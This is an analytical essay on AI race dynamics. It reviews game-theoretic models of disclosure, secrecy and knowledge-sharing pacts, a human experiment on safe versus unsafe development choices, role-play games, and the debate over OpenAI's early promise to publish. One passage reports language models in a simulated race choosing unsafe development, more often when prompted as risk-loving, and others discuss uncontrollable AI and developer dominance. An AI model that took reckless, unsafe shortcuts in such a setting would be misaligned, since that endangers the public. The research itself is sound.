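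Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when luck also affects who wins, whether disclosure or secrecy is safer depends on the race's decisiveness, *m*. In their calculations for the same enmity and μ, disclosure is riskier when *m* is above 6 and secrecy is riskier when it is below. They reason that level rivals who know they are level quickly become careful as luck grows more important, while under secrecy a weak state that assumes it is behind keeps cutting corners. They conclude that information about capabilities is hazardous only in highly decisive races.

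I doubt the figure of 6, because the formula for secrecy doesn't fit the rest of the model. If every state had the same capability, secrecy would hide nothing, so secrecy and disclosure should give the same safety. In that case, with an enmity of 1, safety under disclosure is 2/*m*, but the secrecy formula gives only about 1.4/*m*, so it exaggerates the risk under secrecy. When *m* is 5, the formula implies a risk of about 40%, slightly worse than the 39% under disclosure. Solving the game numerically gives only about 30% under secrecy, so disclosure is still riskier there.

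A weaker version of their conclusion still holds. When *m* is 2, the average risk is below 5% with or without disclosure, so disclosure can do little harm. It can do serious harm only when a small advantage greatly raises a developer's chance of winning, which is most likely late in a race, when everybody knows what remains to be done. The danger depends on how decisive the rivals believe a small advantage to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to it.

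Their historical examples are suggestive but fit only loosely. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. Honest disclosure might have prevented the early rush, but the United States had built more than 1,000 by 1965, most of them after it learned it was ahead. The satellite race fits better. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States discovered that it was narrowly behind, gave its own delayed programme priority, and had a satellite in orbit four months later.

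### When rivals can respond to what they see

Each state in this model chooses its level of safety once. If rivals can watch each other and change course, disclosure also lets each slow down on condition that the other does too.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can keep to the pace of safety research as long as each expects the other to hold back. They then suppose that a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. A longer delay lets a firm get further ahead before its rival reacts, which makes it harder to keep both firms to the slower pace.

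Suppose two firms hold themselves to half their maximum speed so that safety research can keep up, and new models stay hidden for six months. A firm that secretly went at full speed would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. If models stayed hidden for only one month, the lead would be worth about two weeks. Prompt disclosure of internal capabilities therefore makes restraint easier to maintain, even though it also shows rivals that they are level. Disclosure helps most while there is still time to respond. If one last step is enough to win, a firm that sees its rival take that step is too late to respond.

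Safety warnings also disclose progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and began helping defenders fix them. The announcement also showed competitors what Anthropic could build. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a danger and can either warn the public or stay silent. A warning gives a rival reason to slow down, because the danger is real, but also reason to hurry, because a laboratory that finds such a danger is probably advanced. Advanced laboratories lose the most if the rival hurries, so they stay silent more often than others.

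An invented example shows what happens if a government rewards warnings. Suppose 60% of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and a rival gains by hurrying only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 50% likely to be advanced. If the rival hurries, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and any other laboratory loses 1. Preparing a warning costs a random amount between 0 and 5. If a warning benefits its sender by 1, advanced laboratories warn 10% of the time, others warn 15% of the time, and the rival hurries after 25% of warnings. A subsidy that doubles the benefit also doubles all three rates, so the public gets twice as many warnings but the rival hurries four times as often.

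Voluntary warnings still reduce the risk on average if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory will stay silent whenever it expects a warning to add more danger by hurrying its rival than it removes by helping defenders. A subsidy weakens that safeguard by giving the laboratory another reason to warn. Ding finds that offering a confidential channel alongside public warnings makes each public warning much less likely to speed up a rival.

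### Whether a follower becomes safer by catching up

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, more capability makes a state faster but doesn't help it control the technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) assume that knowledge improves both speed and control, and find that closing the gap between rivals can make a race safer.

In the model, two states gain knowledge at random over time, moving through three levels. A state can wait or deploy the strongest version of the technology it knows how to build. A state at level 2 can also deploy the weaker, level-1 version, which it now understands better and can run at much lower risk. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. Both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster, but this preference weakens as enmity rises.

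When the leader is at level 2 and the follower is at level 1, the follower's choice depends on enmity and on how likely a single attempt with the level-1 technology is to settle the race one way or the other. If progress is slow enough or fast enough, and the careful version is safe enough, the product of enmity and that likelihood determines which kind of race is more dangerous.

| Enmity × effectiveness of the level-1 technology | Riskier situation |
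|---|---|
| At most twice the risk of the careful version | Neither, because both states wait until one reaches level 3 |
| Above that, up to a threshold | Level race |
| Above the threshold | Race with a gap |

In the middle row, the follower has too little to gain from a gamble, so it waits. If it catches up, both states deploy the careful version, and the risk rises. In the bottom row, the follower is desperate enough, and has good enough technology, to gamble immediately. In one illustration, the gamble has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If the follower reached level 2, it could get the same performance with a 1% chance, so catching up makes it safer. When the follower is reckless, the leader may also act sooner to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

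A close race is safer when the follower badly wants to win and has a real chance of doing so, but more dangerous when the follower would have waited if it were further behind. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern with three states. At intermediate levels of enmity and effectiveness, the safest arrangement can be two evenly matched leaders and one follower.

These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium. When there are several, rivals who distrust each other might end up in a more dangerous one. Whether the results apply to AI depends mainly on whether a follower that catches up also learns to control what it builds. If it copies a rival's methods without the safety knowledge behind them, the earlier models apply better.

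Openness can raise or lower the risk. Shared research may lower it by helping a desperate, capable follower catch up with the leader, but may also strengthen a follower that was previously too weak to gamble. A leader that expects its secrets to leak also has reason to use its advantage before losing it.

### Sharing safety methods alone

Bostrom considered publishing safety methods clearly good, and in the Armstrong model it is. Stafford and colleagues find an exception, which arises because making a technology safer also makes it more tempting to use.

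In one example, enmity is 0.3, the careful version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and one state starts with a lead. If the strongest version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys it before mastering the technology, and they use the careful version if they become level. Between about 17% and 20%, they deploy the strongest version once they are level, and below 17% they always deploy it. A safety method that cut the strongest version's risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead level rivals to switch to it from the careful version, raising the risk they take from 5% to 16%. Further improvements would help, because the states would already be using the strongest version.

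This is less of a problem in bitter rivalries, where states would deploy the strongest version anyway and any improvement makes it safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a method until it removes most of the danger, or work on making less powerful versions safer so that states could use those instead. For AI, waiting has an obvious drawback, because a developer that would have gone ahead regardless does so without the partial improvement.

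Another objection is that developers will leave safety work to others. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a related problem by letting the loser's precautions affect the risk as well as the winner's, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests along the way. If the winner's safety has weight γ (gamma) and the loser's has weight 1 − γ, a state that doesn't know anyone's capability multiplies its usual level of safety by

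γ + (1 − γ) × (1 − enmity)

With equal weights and an enmity of 0.9, that is 0.55. Each state cuts its precautions almost in half, because much of the benefit now goes to a rival whose success it hardly values. Carbon emissions pose the same problem, since a country that cuts them pays the full cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit.

Published safety methods could have a similar effect, although the model doesn't include them. A laboratory that expects to read its rivals' methods for free has less reason to pay for its own safety research. This matters less if one laboratory's methods don't work on another's systems, because each laboratory must then develop its own tests and safeguards.

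Emery-Xu and colleagues propose giving safety knowledge to the leader when losers can also cause disasters, even though weak followers may seem more reckless. When the loser's safety counts, a weak state has a reason to be careful even if it expects to lose. The moderately strong states then take the largest risks, and they are more likely to win than the weak ones. The leader's precautions also affect the overall risk the most, and knowledge that makes safety easier to achieve lets the leader protect its lead without neglecting safety.

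The proposal works only if the leader uses the knowledge for safety instead of deploying something stronger. It would also be a mistake to withhold the knowledge from a capable, desperate follower of the kind Stafford and colleagues describe, since that follower may be about to gamble. Paying whoever supplies the safety methods would at least preserve the incentive to develop them, because a laboratory that fell behind could still sell its safety research to the leader.

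### Knowledge in return for restraint

A leader can also share its knowledge with a rival in exchange for the rival leaving the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) take this idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they aren't building bombs.

In one model, two states accumulate ordinary AI discoveries, which bring immediate benefits. Any new discovery might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race and gives its owner a lasting advantage. Research is expensive and sometimes causes failures that harm both states.

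Under the pact, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, both go back to racing for good. No court or world government enforces the pact, so it lasts only if each state prefers it to the race that would follow a breach. Whether they do depends on the size of the gap.

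| Benefit of ordinary discoveries | Gaps at which the states can avoid a race |
|---|---|
| Low | Every gap above some minimum |
| Intermediate, with transformative AI distant and very valuable | Only gaps between a minimum and a maximum |
| Very high | None |

When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind has no reason to race. It may give up without any agreement, or the leader may share knowledge just to prevent the failures that the follower's research would cause.

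In Stafford and Trager's example of the intermediate case, each state that does research makes a discovery in 40% of periods, and one discovery in ten is transformative. Winning gives a payoff of 1 per period and losing gives −4. The pact to share knowledge holds if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the follower breaks the pact because it values its chance of overtaking more than the shared knowledge. If the leader is three or more ahead, it breaks the pact because it would probably win anyway and prefers to keep its discoveries to itself.

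Higher stakes can make this agreement easier to reach. The leader agrees to share because the follower could catch up and win the race. If the penalty for losing is only 1 instead of 4, that threat is too weak, and the leader refuses to share whatever the gap between them.

Money can be a poor substitute for shared knowledge, which keeps the follower close enough to punish a broken promise. If the leader pays the follower to stop research but shares nothing, the gap grows until the follower is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. A follower that expects this will resume research while it still has a chance. The leader, anticipating that, may never offer to pay.

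Cheating seriously threatens the pact but doesn't always end it. The follower might do research in secret, or the leader might hide its discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that the pact can survive secret research if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if failures are likely or costly. When the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can instead hand over one discovery at fixed intervals, though chance may then close the gap between them and end the arrangement. Stafford and Trager test each kind of secrecy separately, so their results don't show that a pact would survive both at once.

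The main precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first wanted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade. The final treaty promised these countries help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries are now able to build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

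It is uncertain how much of that restraint came from the exchange, since many countries also relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Some research finds that civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek weapons, although one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. AI would be harder to divide in this way if the discoveries that make AI systems useful also bring transformative AI closer. In the model, these discoveries do both, and the follower holds back only because resuming its research would end the pact.

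The pact also reduces only some of the danger. It halves the number of states whose research can cause failures, but the leader still builds transformative AI alone, and the model includes no special risk of catastrophe from that last step. Without a competitor, the leader has time to be careful, but the agreement doesn't require it to be.

Publishing discoveries openly would undermine the exchange. The leader can trade only knowledge that the follower couldn't get otherwise, and it has to be able to withhold further knowledge if the follower starts racing again. If the leader publishes its discoveries, the follower gets the same benefits without giving up anything in return.

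## An experiment in which people played an AI race

Formal models depend on assumptions about what developers want and how well they reason. A few researchers have instead put people into simplified AI races and recorded what they did. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han (July 2026), reports on 340 people who played such a race in pairs. Players tended to do what their rival had just done. The data support this simpler finding much more strongly than the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development, which they support only weakly.

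### Safe and unsafe steps

The game is based on an earlier model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which two teams must each complete a fixed number of development steps. Each round, a team works either safely, at a cost, or unsafely, which is free and faster by a factor *s*. The teams share a small income every round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that always works unsafely has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its earnings, and a team that works unsafely half the time has half that probability. Over many races, players imitate the strategies that earn most.

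In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and both teams work unsafely, they earn the prize at 1.5 times the rate, which makes up for the risk as long as *p* is below a third. Above a third, both teams would earn more if both worked safely.

But a safe team shares the prize with a safe rival and gets none of it against an unsafe one. An unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind, unsafe work wins three times as much of the prize on average, and wins it 1.5 times as fast. It therefore pays unless the chance of escaping disaster is below 1 in 4.5, which means a *p* above 78%. In general, players earn more if everyone is safe when

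*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

but they settle on safe work only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

Between 33% and 78%, the teams end up working unsafely, even though they would all earn more if they were all cautious. With five teams, the upper limit rises to 94%, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the others.

In a long race, the prize is distant, so the income from each round matters more. Safe teams then do well, and so do conditional teams, which start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Han and colleagues find that teams can even be so careful that they earn less. If each round's income is four times the cost of safe work and nobody inspects the teams, conditional teams tend to displace unsafe ones once *p* is above 25%, although everyone would earn more by working unsafely until *p* reaches 50%. These comparisons count only the developers' earnings, not harm to the public.

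The excess of caution depends on how the formulas assign risk. A conditional team facing an unsafe rival works unsafely in almost every round, but the formulas treat it as bearing no risk because it comes second. The excess disappears when Han and colleagues let a disaster wipe out both teams' earnings.

Both teams start level in this model, so it can't show the effect of a lead. The short and long races differ in how much the prize is worth compared with ordinary business. Caution persists when the prize is comparatively small, a condition that the argument credited to Hanson depends on.

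Who competes with whom also affects how often players work unsafely. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the players in a network where a few competed with many others and most competed with only a few. Unsafe work became much rarer in both short and long races. Networks that gave everyone the same number of competitors made almost no difference.

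### The rules and the predictions

Between June 2024 and July 2025, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The players were 28 years old on average, and 44% were South African.

Each player ran a company racing one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Both then saw the other's choice and both companies' positions. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of stopping after the fifth and after every later round,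 so nobody knew which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds.

Whoever had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. The winner then risked a setback that would cancel all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser kept their small earnings and faced no such risk.

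The table shows what a player could expect to earn, in points, from two fixed plans.

| Player's plan | Rival's plan | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | **59** | **59** |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | **109** | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | **61** | **27** | **7** |

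At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, it is better to make the same choice as the rival.

However, always choosing Safe is easy to exploit. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win by half a step, with a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 points instead of 59. When players are level, one Unsafe choice can decide the race, much as in the Armstrong model.

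Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people more willing to take risks, as measured by a choice among six gambles, would behave differently from the rest. They added the 10% group after seeing that many people started with Unsafe, which they had not expected from their original model.

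Neither prediction came true. People chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. The gamble they had picked did not reliably predict how they would play. The gap between the 10% group and the other two was barely statistically significant in a simple comparison (*p* = 0.049 for each), and was not significant in an analysis that allowed for the two players in a pair influencing each other.

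*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study that Han also worked on, reports that the experiment's evolutionary model, at its main setting, predicted 99%, 98% and 2% Unsafe. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% should therefore have nearly ended unsafe play, but it had no measurable effect. The model fits the data better if its players copy whatever earns most much less reliably and try things at random more often.

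### Ahead, behind or level

After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 of the players. Their findings are exploratory, so they need to be confirmed in new data.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high (95% confidence interval about 1.9 to 3.0), enough to raise a 45% chance to 66%. When Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data with a different method, the rival's last move accounted for nearly half of their model's predictive power. That move may not be the whole cause, because it was itself partly a response to earlier rounds. But copying is common in other repeated games, and at the two higher risk levels it made financial sense.

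Players could copy each other only because every round revealed what the rival had done. Openness about conduct can spread either care or carelessness, depending on how the rival behaves. The experiment had no group in which players couldn't see each other's choices, so it doesn't show which effect would be larger.

The evidence about position is much weaker. In the simpler analyses, players who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A more detailed analysis allowed the effect of a lead to depend on what both players had done in the previous round. The table shows its results, calculated from the published coefficients.

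| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

Only the first row clearly fits the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, and that result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). It is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice of the game (*p* = 0.113). Pham and colleagues also sorted the players into four types by how they played. Only 5.6% were in the group that tried to catch up when behind, though Pham and colleagues warn that the grouping is rough.

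Part of the difficulty is that a player's position in this game depends on their past choices. Both players complete the same number of rounds, so a player can be ahead only by having chosen Unsafe more often than the rival. Comparing leaders with followers therefore partly means comparing bold people with cautious ones. Winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, but the rules guarantee that winners choose it more often. To measure how being behind affects people, researchers would have to give some players a head start at random.

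The analysis also provides little evidence about closeness, because it measures how far a player is ahead or behind without testing whether people take more risks when the gap is small in either direction. Hanson's argument depends on the prize shrinking in a close race, and the experiment doesn't test that. A player who wins by half a step gets the same 100 points as one who wins by five.

In the Armstrong model, the danger depends only on the leader's precautions. The experiment is similar in that only the winner can suffer a setback, so a follower who takes risks and still loses does no damage. The follower's haste matters if it overtakes the leader or if the leader hurries in response. The copying result suggests that leaders do respond, but they react to what the follower has done, whereas Armstrong's leader cuts precautions in advance to stay ahead. If every developer's carelessness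 endangers everyone, as in Polborn's model, a reckless follower is dangerous even if it never catches up.

### A private disaster, two pounds and two players

The biggest obstacle to applying these results to AI is that a disaster hurt only the player whose choices caused it. A player who was hopelessly behind earned 1.4 points more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival did, and ran no risk as long as they lost. A player safely ahead had the opposite incentive. At a maximum risk of 60%, one more Unsafe choice in a nine-round race gained that player 1.4 points but added almost 7 percentage points to the chance of losing about 110, an expected loss of about 7 points.

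The rules therefore rewarded people for being careful when ahead and careless when behind, yet people followed that pattern only weakly. Executives of a company that is behind in a real race can't expect to escape a global catastrophe, so they have a reason to be careful that the losing players lacked. Han and colleagues found that having the disaster affect every team made little difference in short races, but a losing team in their model has almost nothing left to lose, unlike those executives.

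The stakes were also tiny. The £2 prize equalled the fixed payment for taking part, so players had some reason to care about it, but a setback cost them only a bonus. Some may have gambled out of curiosity. The lack of any difference between a 60% and a 90% maximum risk suggests that many didn't weigh the risk closely. A company's board, with months to decide and advisers to consult, might. Low stakes cast less doubt on the copying, since people do the same in many other experiments.

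Every race in the experiment had two players, so it can't show how additional rivals affect behavior. Pham and colleagues had language models play versions with three to five companies, and found no steady rise or fall in Unsafe choices as the number of companies grew. Position in the race had no consistent effect either. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading or tied. Because these results change so much with the wording of the prompt, they are poor evidence about how companies would behave.

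### Role-played races

Role-playing exercises include more of what complicates a real race, such as governments, spying and negotiation, but they measure less. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually, 8 to 12 people formed four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and divided up their research effort, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decided what happened. When a team deployed the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll usually determined whether it was safe.

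No team ever delayed that deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many players already knew about the dangers of AI. Players representing companies urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves until the end. Teams sometimes agreed to pause at an earlier stage, which tended to lead to better endings. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, somebody usually broke it.

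The races were often close, with several teams reaching the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each team rolled separately for safety, and one failure was enough to spoil the outcome for everyone. Large leads were also dangerous, because in quite a few games the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, as Katzke and Futerman fear a real government might.

The three facilitators' account of these games is weaker evidence than the experiment. They had helped design the game, judged the players' moves, and then wrote up their own impressions, with completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They had built the game to make companies race ahead unless governments acted, so the racing partly reflects their own assumption. A team deciding whether to deploy on the final turn also had no later turn in which waiting could pay off, so the refusals to delay may be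 due as much to the game ending as to how companies behave.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when all research was public, the companies almost always raced to advance their technology as fast as they could. A published breakthrough could also let several teams reach the final stage together. Secrecy did little to calm the games, since teams stole each other's models and research methods so often that a secret project's success frequently depended on who was better at hacking. The facilitators didn't run matched games with open and secret research, so their experience doesn't show whether publication made the racing worse.

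## OpenAI's promise to publish, and the case against it

OpenAI's founders set out to make AI safer by sharing it freely. They feared that Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind, would build AGI first and control it alone, so they promised to publish their research to prevent anyone from doing that. By 2023, OpenAI was keeping secret how its best model worked. A lawsuit has since made many of the founders' emails public, so outsiders can compare the founders' private reasons with their public ones.

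### Why the founders wanted many AIs

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, somebody other than Google should do it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). A month later he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he called the "distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

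The laboratory opened that December as a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. Altman went further, telling the journalist Steven Levy that everything the group developed would be available to everyone.

Levy asked whether this would also help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and that together they can contain the bad ones. He expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He said nothing could counteract a single supremely powerful AI if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted a similar answer for Wired magazine in March 2016, saying that many agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

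Like OpenAI's founders, Hanson prefers many comparable AIs to a single dominant one, but he expected copying and trade to keep leads small without special effort. The founders thought domination was likely enough to justify starting a new laboratory. Hanson counted mostly on customers, property rights and liability law for protection, while the founders counted on well-behaved AIs to stop badly behaved ones. The founders' argument concerns the period after many people have powerful AI. It gives no reason to expect developers to be careful while they are building it, which is what the view credited to Hanson is about.

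The founders' behaviour suggests that fear of a dominant rival made them hurry. On launch day Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make huge counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits and was "planning to go to war over this". The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, listed an "overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things OpenAI needed to build safe AGI. OpenAI was now seeking the kind of lead it had been founded to prevent. Hanson had warned in 2008 that people who expect a total technological war tend to bring one about.

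Publishing also helped OpenAI hire. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. As Bostrom points out, the most talented young researchers gain most from showing off their work, so a lab that wants them has a selfish reason to be open.

The promise had limits from the start, though few of them were public. Altman's first plan included ongoing discussion of what to open-source and what to withhold. In November 2015 he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reposted the launch announcement the day it came out. In that version, the announcement promised to distribute AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". OpenAI's current copy lacks the word "safely".

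### Alexander's objection

The blogger Scott Alexander replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He imagined people in the 1920s who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invented a bomb that anyone could build from car parts and sent instructions to every household. This prevented a monopoly, but a small mistake in building the bomb would destroy a hemisphere, and everyone was dead within a week.

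Alexander described an AI race between Dr. Good, who tests a system for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't test at all. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, whose head start would then leave time to run the tests. But if Dr. Good publishes everything short of the finished system, Dr. Amoral can download it and finish the job immediately, so the most careless developer in the world sets the pace for everyone.

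Alexander accepted that publication would be tolerable if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. Many developers would then have similarly capable AIs and time to correct their faults, and publication would keep any one developer from becoming too powerful. He thought publication would be disastrous if AI improved quickly and was hard to control. An AI as clever as a cow might become superhuman within weeks, and tests of the weaker system might reveal little about the stronger one. A careful developer would need to pause between those stages to work out how to keep the system stable, and publication would remove the chance to do so.

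He argued from evolution that we should expect a fast takeoff. He estimated that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, and that people needed only tens of thousands more to reach nuclear weapons. This shows that a modest difference in intelligence can have enormous effects. It is weaker evidence about how quickly developers can produce that difference, because they may need many separate improvements and many chips.

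Alexander mostly paired slow takeoff with easy control, and fast takeoff with hard control. But takeoff speed and the difficulty of control can vary independently, as the table shows.

| Takeoff | If control is easy | If control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Publication spreads power at little risk | Careless developers cause accidents, but others may have time to respond |
| Fast | Publication gives more developers a chance to take the last step and dominate | A careless developer can cause a catastrophe before anyone responds |

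Up to late 2026, AI has been closest to the slow and hard case, since language models have improved over years and developers still can't control them reliably. Publication is tolerable in that case only if people learn from the early accidents and act on what they learn. Hanson expects them to, because he thinks there will be many near misses for every real disaster.

Alexander also doubted that publication would prevent much harm. Microsoft once seemed likely to dominate computing, but competitors overtook it, and governments can break up or regulate a company that grows too strong. A company with AI could escape these checks only if it became more powerful than the government before officials could react. That would be a fast takeoff, in which OpenAI's plan stops working.

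This is a good argument against the founders, but it leaves out takeoffs of intermediate speed. In the gradual takeoff that Kokotajlo describes, a company could turn a lead of several months into a decisive one. Publication might prevent that and still leave developers months for testing. OpenAI's original plan therefore makes the most sense if takeoff is fast enough for a short lead to be dangerous but slow enough for people to catch mistakes.

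Three weeks after the launch, the founders had privately accepted that publication would have to stop. In January 2016 somebody sent Musk the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded it to the other founders, and Sutskever answered within an hour. His email, in *OpenAI Email Archives*, gave no counter-argument and said that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. He added that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

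Sutskever also added that an unscrupulous developer would need an overwhelming amount of hardware to exploit published research, a condition Alexander had passed over quickly. If AGI takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, only the few companies and governments that can afford them could build it from a paper. This makes publishing research less dangerous than posting bomb instructions to every household, but the hardware requirement doesn't help if one of those few is careless. It also offers less protection when a trained model is published, because running a model takes far less hardware than creating it.

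### What a leader loses when everyone has its algorithms

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2017 without assuming that anyone had bad intentions. He expects openness to bring more developers near the front of the race when someone is about to build superintelligence, because when algorithms and code are shared, developers differ mainly in computing power and data.

The leader can then no longer pause for work that can start only once the rest of the system is finished, such as the six months of control work in Bostrom's example. The developer needs to be at least six months ahead at that point, because neither good preparation nor a lead it had years earlier can replace those months.

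The leader also loses the option of running a safer system that performs worse. Bostrom thinks the worse performance might only have to be temporary. A developer with a large enough lead could use the slower system while it looked for a safety method that reduced performance less, or while it negotiated an agreement not to launch faster and more dangerous systems. In a close race, a competitor's faster system would overtake it before either effort succeeded.

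Bostrom sees one political benefit in openness, because it makes the race closer and so makes it less likely that a small group will capture the future. But he adds that openness could also help a small group win. Suppose, for example, that AGI requires three key ideas. A lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one in the time available, and a team of twenty has an 88% chance. If everybody works in secret, the team has a 68% chance of finding all three and the lone researcher has a 0.1% chance, so the team is almost 700 times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are already public, the team is only about nine times as likely as the lone researcher to find the third.

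That matters if the last obstacle to AGI is an idea. If the obstacle is computing power, openness favours whoever can buy the most chips, which usually means large companies and governments. OpenAI's leaders came to believe it was computing power. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that computing power would be necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient. He said competitors could copy a published algorithm almost immediately. If OpenAI couldn't match Google's spending and kept publishing, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free".

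The emails contain one clear case of this. Sutskever reported in July 2017 that DeepMind had used an OpenAI algorithm to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. OpenAI's publication policy was meant to prevent Google from dominating AI, but it was giving Google useful methods. OpenAI also benefited from Google's research, building its GPT models on the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017. Open research probably narrowed the gap between the two companies, as Bostrom's argument implies, and OpenAI may well have gained more.

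### Many AIs with the same flaw

Bostrom doubts the founders' main claim, that many AIs would keep a bad one in check. He notes that modern humans also competed with one another, but this did little to protect the other human species living alongside them. Keeping a bad AI in check also depends on defence being roughly as easy as attack. If it becomes cheap to engineer a destructive microbe and very expensive to stop one, a large number of well-behaved AIs may not help. Giving more people access to the technology would make it more likely that one of them released the microbe.

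Altman now takes this danger seriously. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) gives the example of very capable models that make it easier to create a new pathogen, and calls for countermeasures that work against any pathogen. He is more hopeful about software, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The founders' claim is therefore least plausible for pathogens, the threat that could kill the most people, and more plausible for attacks on software.

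Openness also makes the AIs more likely to share a flaw, because developers with access to the same code tend to reuse it. Suppose ten developers each build an AI, and each design has a 10% chance of a serious control flaw. The table compares ten independent designs with ten copies of one design.

| | Ten independent designs | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one AI is flawed | 65% | 10% |
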